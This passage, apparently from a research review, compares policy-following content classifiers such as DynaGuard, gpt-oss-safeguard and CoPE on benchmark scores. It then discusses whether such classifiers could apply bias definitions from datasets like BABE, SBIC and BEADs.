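Hoover and colleagues tested DynaGuard on 543 examples containing no individual rule from its training data. The version with 8 billion weights reached an F1 of 0.73, against 0.70 for GPT-4o mini and 0.13 for Llama Guard 3. They also trained a smaller model on different kinds of data, which shows where the improvement came from. WildGuard, in the last column, tests conventional harm detection.

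| Training data | F1 on new rules | F1 on WildGuard |
|---|---|---|
| None (Qwen3-4B) | 0.27 | 0.41 |
| Conventional safety datasets | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| Conversations under varied policies | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Half of each | 0.67 | 0.77 |

Training on varied policies greatly improved the model's ability to apply new rules, while training on conventional safety data barely helped. The policy training also raised the WildGuard score by 0.27, even though its data contained no standard list of harms. The model trained on safety data still did better on WildGuard, so labelled examples of the target task remained valuable.

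OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a less encouraging result. The models received several policies at once, and an answer counted as correct only if it was right for every policy. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model was right on 46% of the texts, compared with 33% for the model it was built from and 43% for the much larger GPT-5. This measure is strict, since a model that was right 86% of the time on each of five policies would get only 47% of the texts completely right if its errors were independent. OpenAI doesn't state how many policies each text had or whether the models had trained on them, so the test is weak evidence of how well the models handle new policies.

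OpenAI also reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and that the model's reasoning is too slow and expensive to apply to everything on a large platform. In some areas, the company first uses small classifiers to find texts that may be relevant, then applies its internal reasoning model only to those. CoPE avoids much of this delay and expense because it outputs a single token, but it does not explain its verdict.

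### Whether these classifiers can apply definitions of bias

None of the three projects reports a score on a bias detection dataset such as BABE, BASIL or SBIC. OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard on BBQ, but that test scored the model's own answers to the questions, not its ability to detect bias in text.

Definitions of bias may be harder to apply than the policies in these tests. Chakrabarti and colleagues require human readers of a policy to agree with an F1 of at least 0.9, and they warn that highly subjective categories may not reach it. Agreement among BABE's annotators corresponds to an F1 of about 0.70. CoPE performs worst on harassment, possibly for the same reason, although the researchers don't know whether the subject or the labels are the cause.

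CoPE's policies also leave out anything that a reader can't judge from the text, such as whether a claim is true or what the author intended. Several bias datasets have labels that depend on such information, including SBIC's labels for intent and BASIL's labels for informational bias. A policy for a stereotype dataset could list common stereotypes, but it would miss any that its writer left out.

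BABE's definition is a better candidate because slanted wording is visible in the sentence. Its guidelines would need clearer rules for borderline cases, which would change some labels, so even a classifier that followed the new guidelines perfectly would disagree with some of BABE's published labels.

Researchers could test policy-reading classifiers on texts that already have labels under two definitions. BEADs contains 8,000 SBIC texts that Raza and colleagues relabelled under their own definition of bias. A classifier could judge each text twice, once with SBIC's definition of offensiveness and once with the BEADs definition. The texts whose labels differ would be the most informative, because a classifier that gave the same verdict both times would get one of the two wrong. Human annotators should first check these texts under both definitions, because some of the differences will be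 annotation errors and GPT-4 drafted the BEADs labels.
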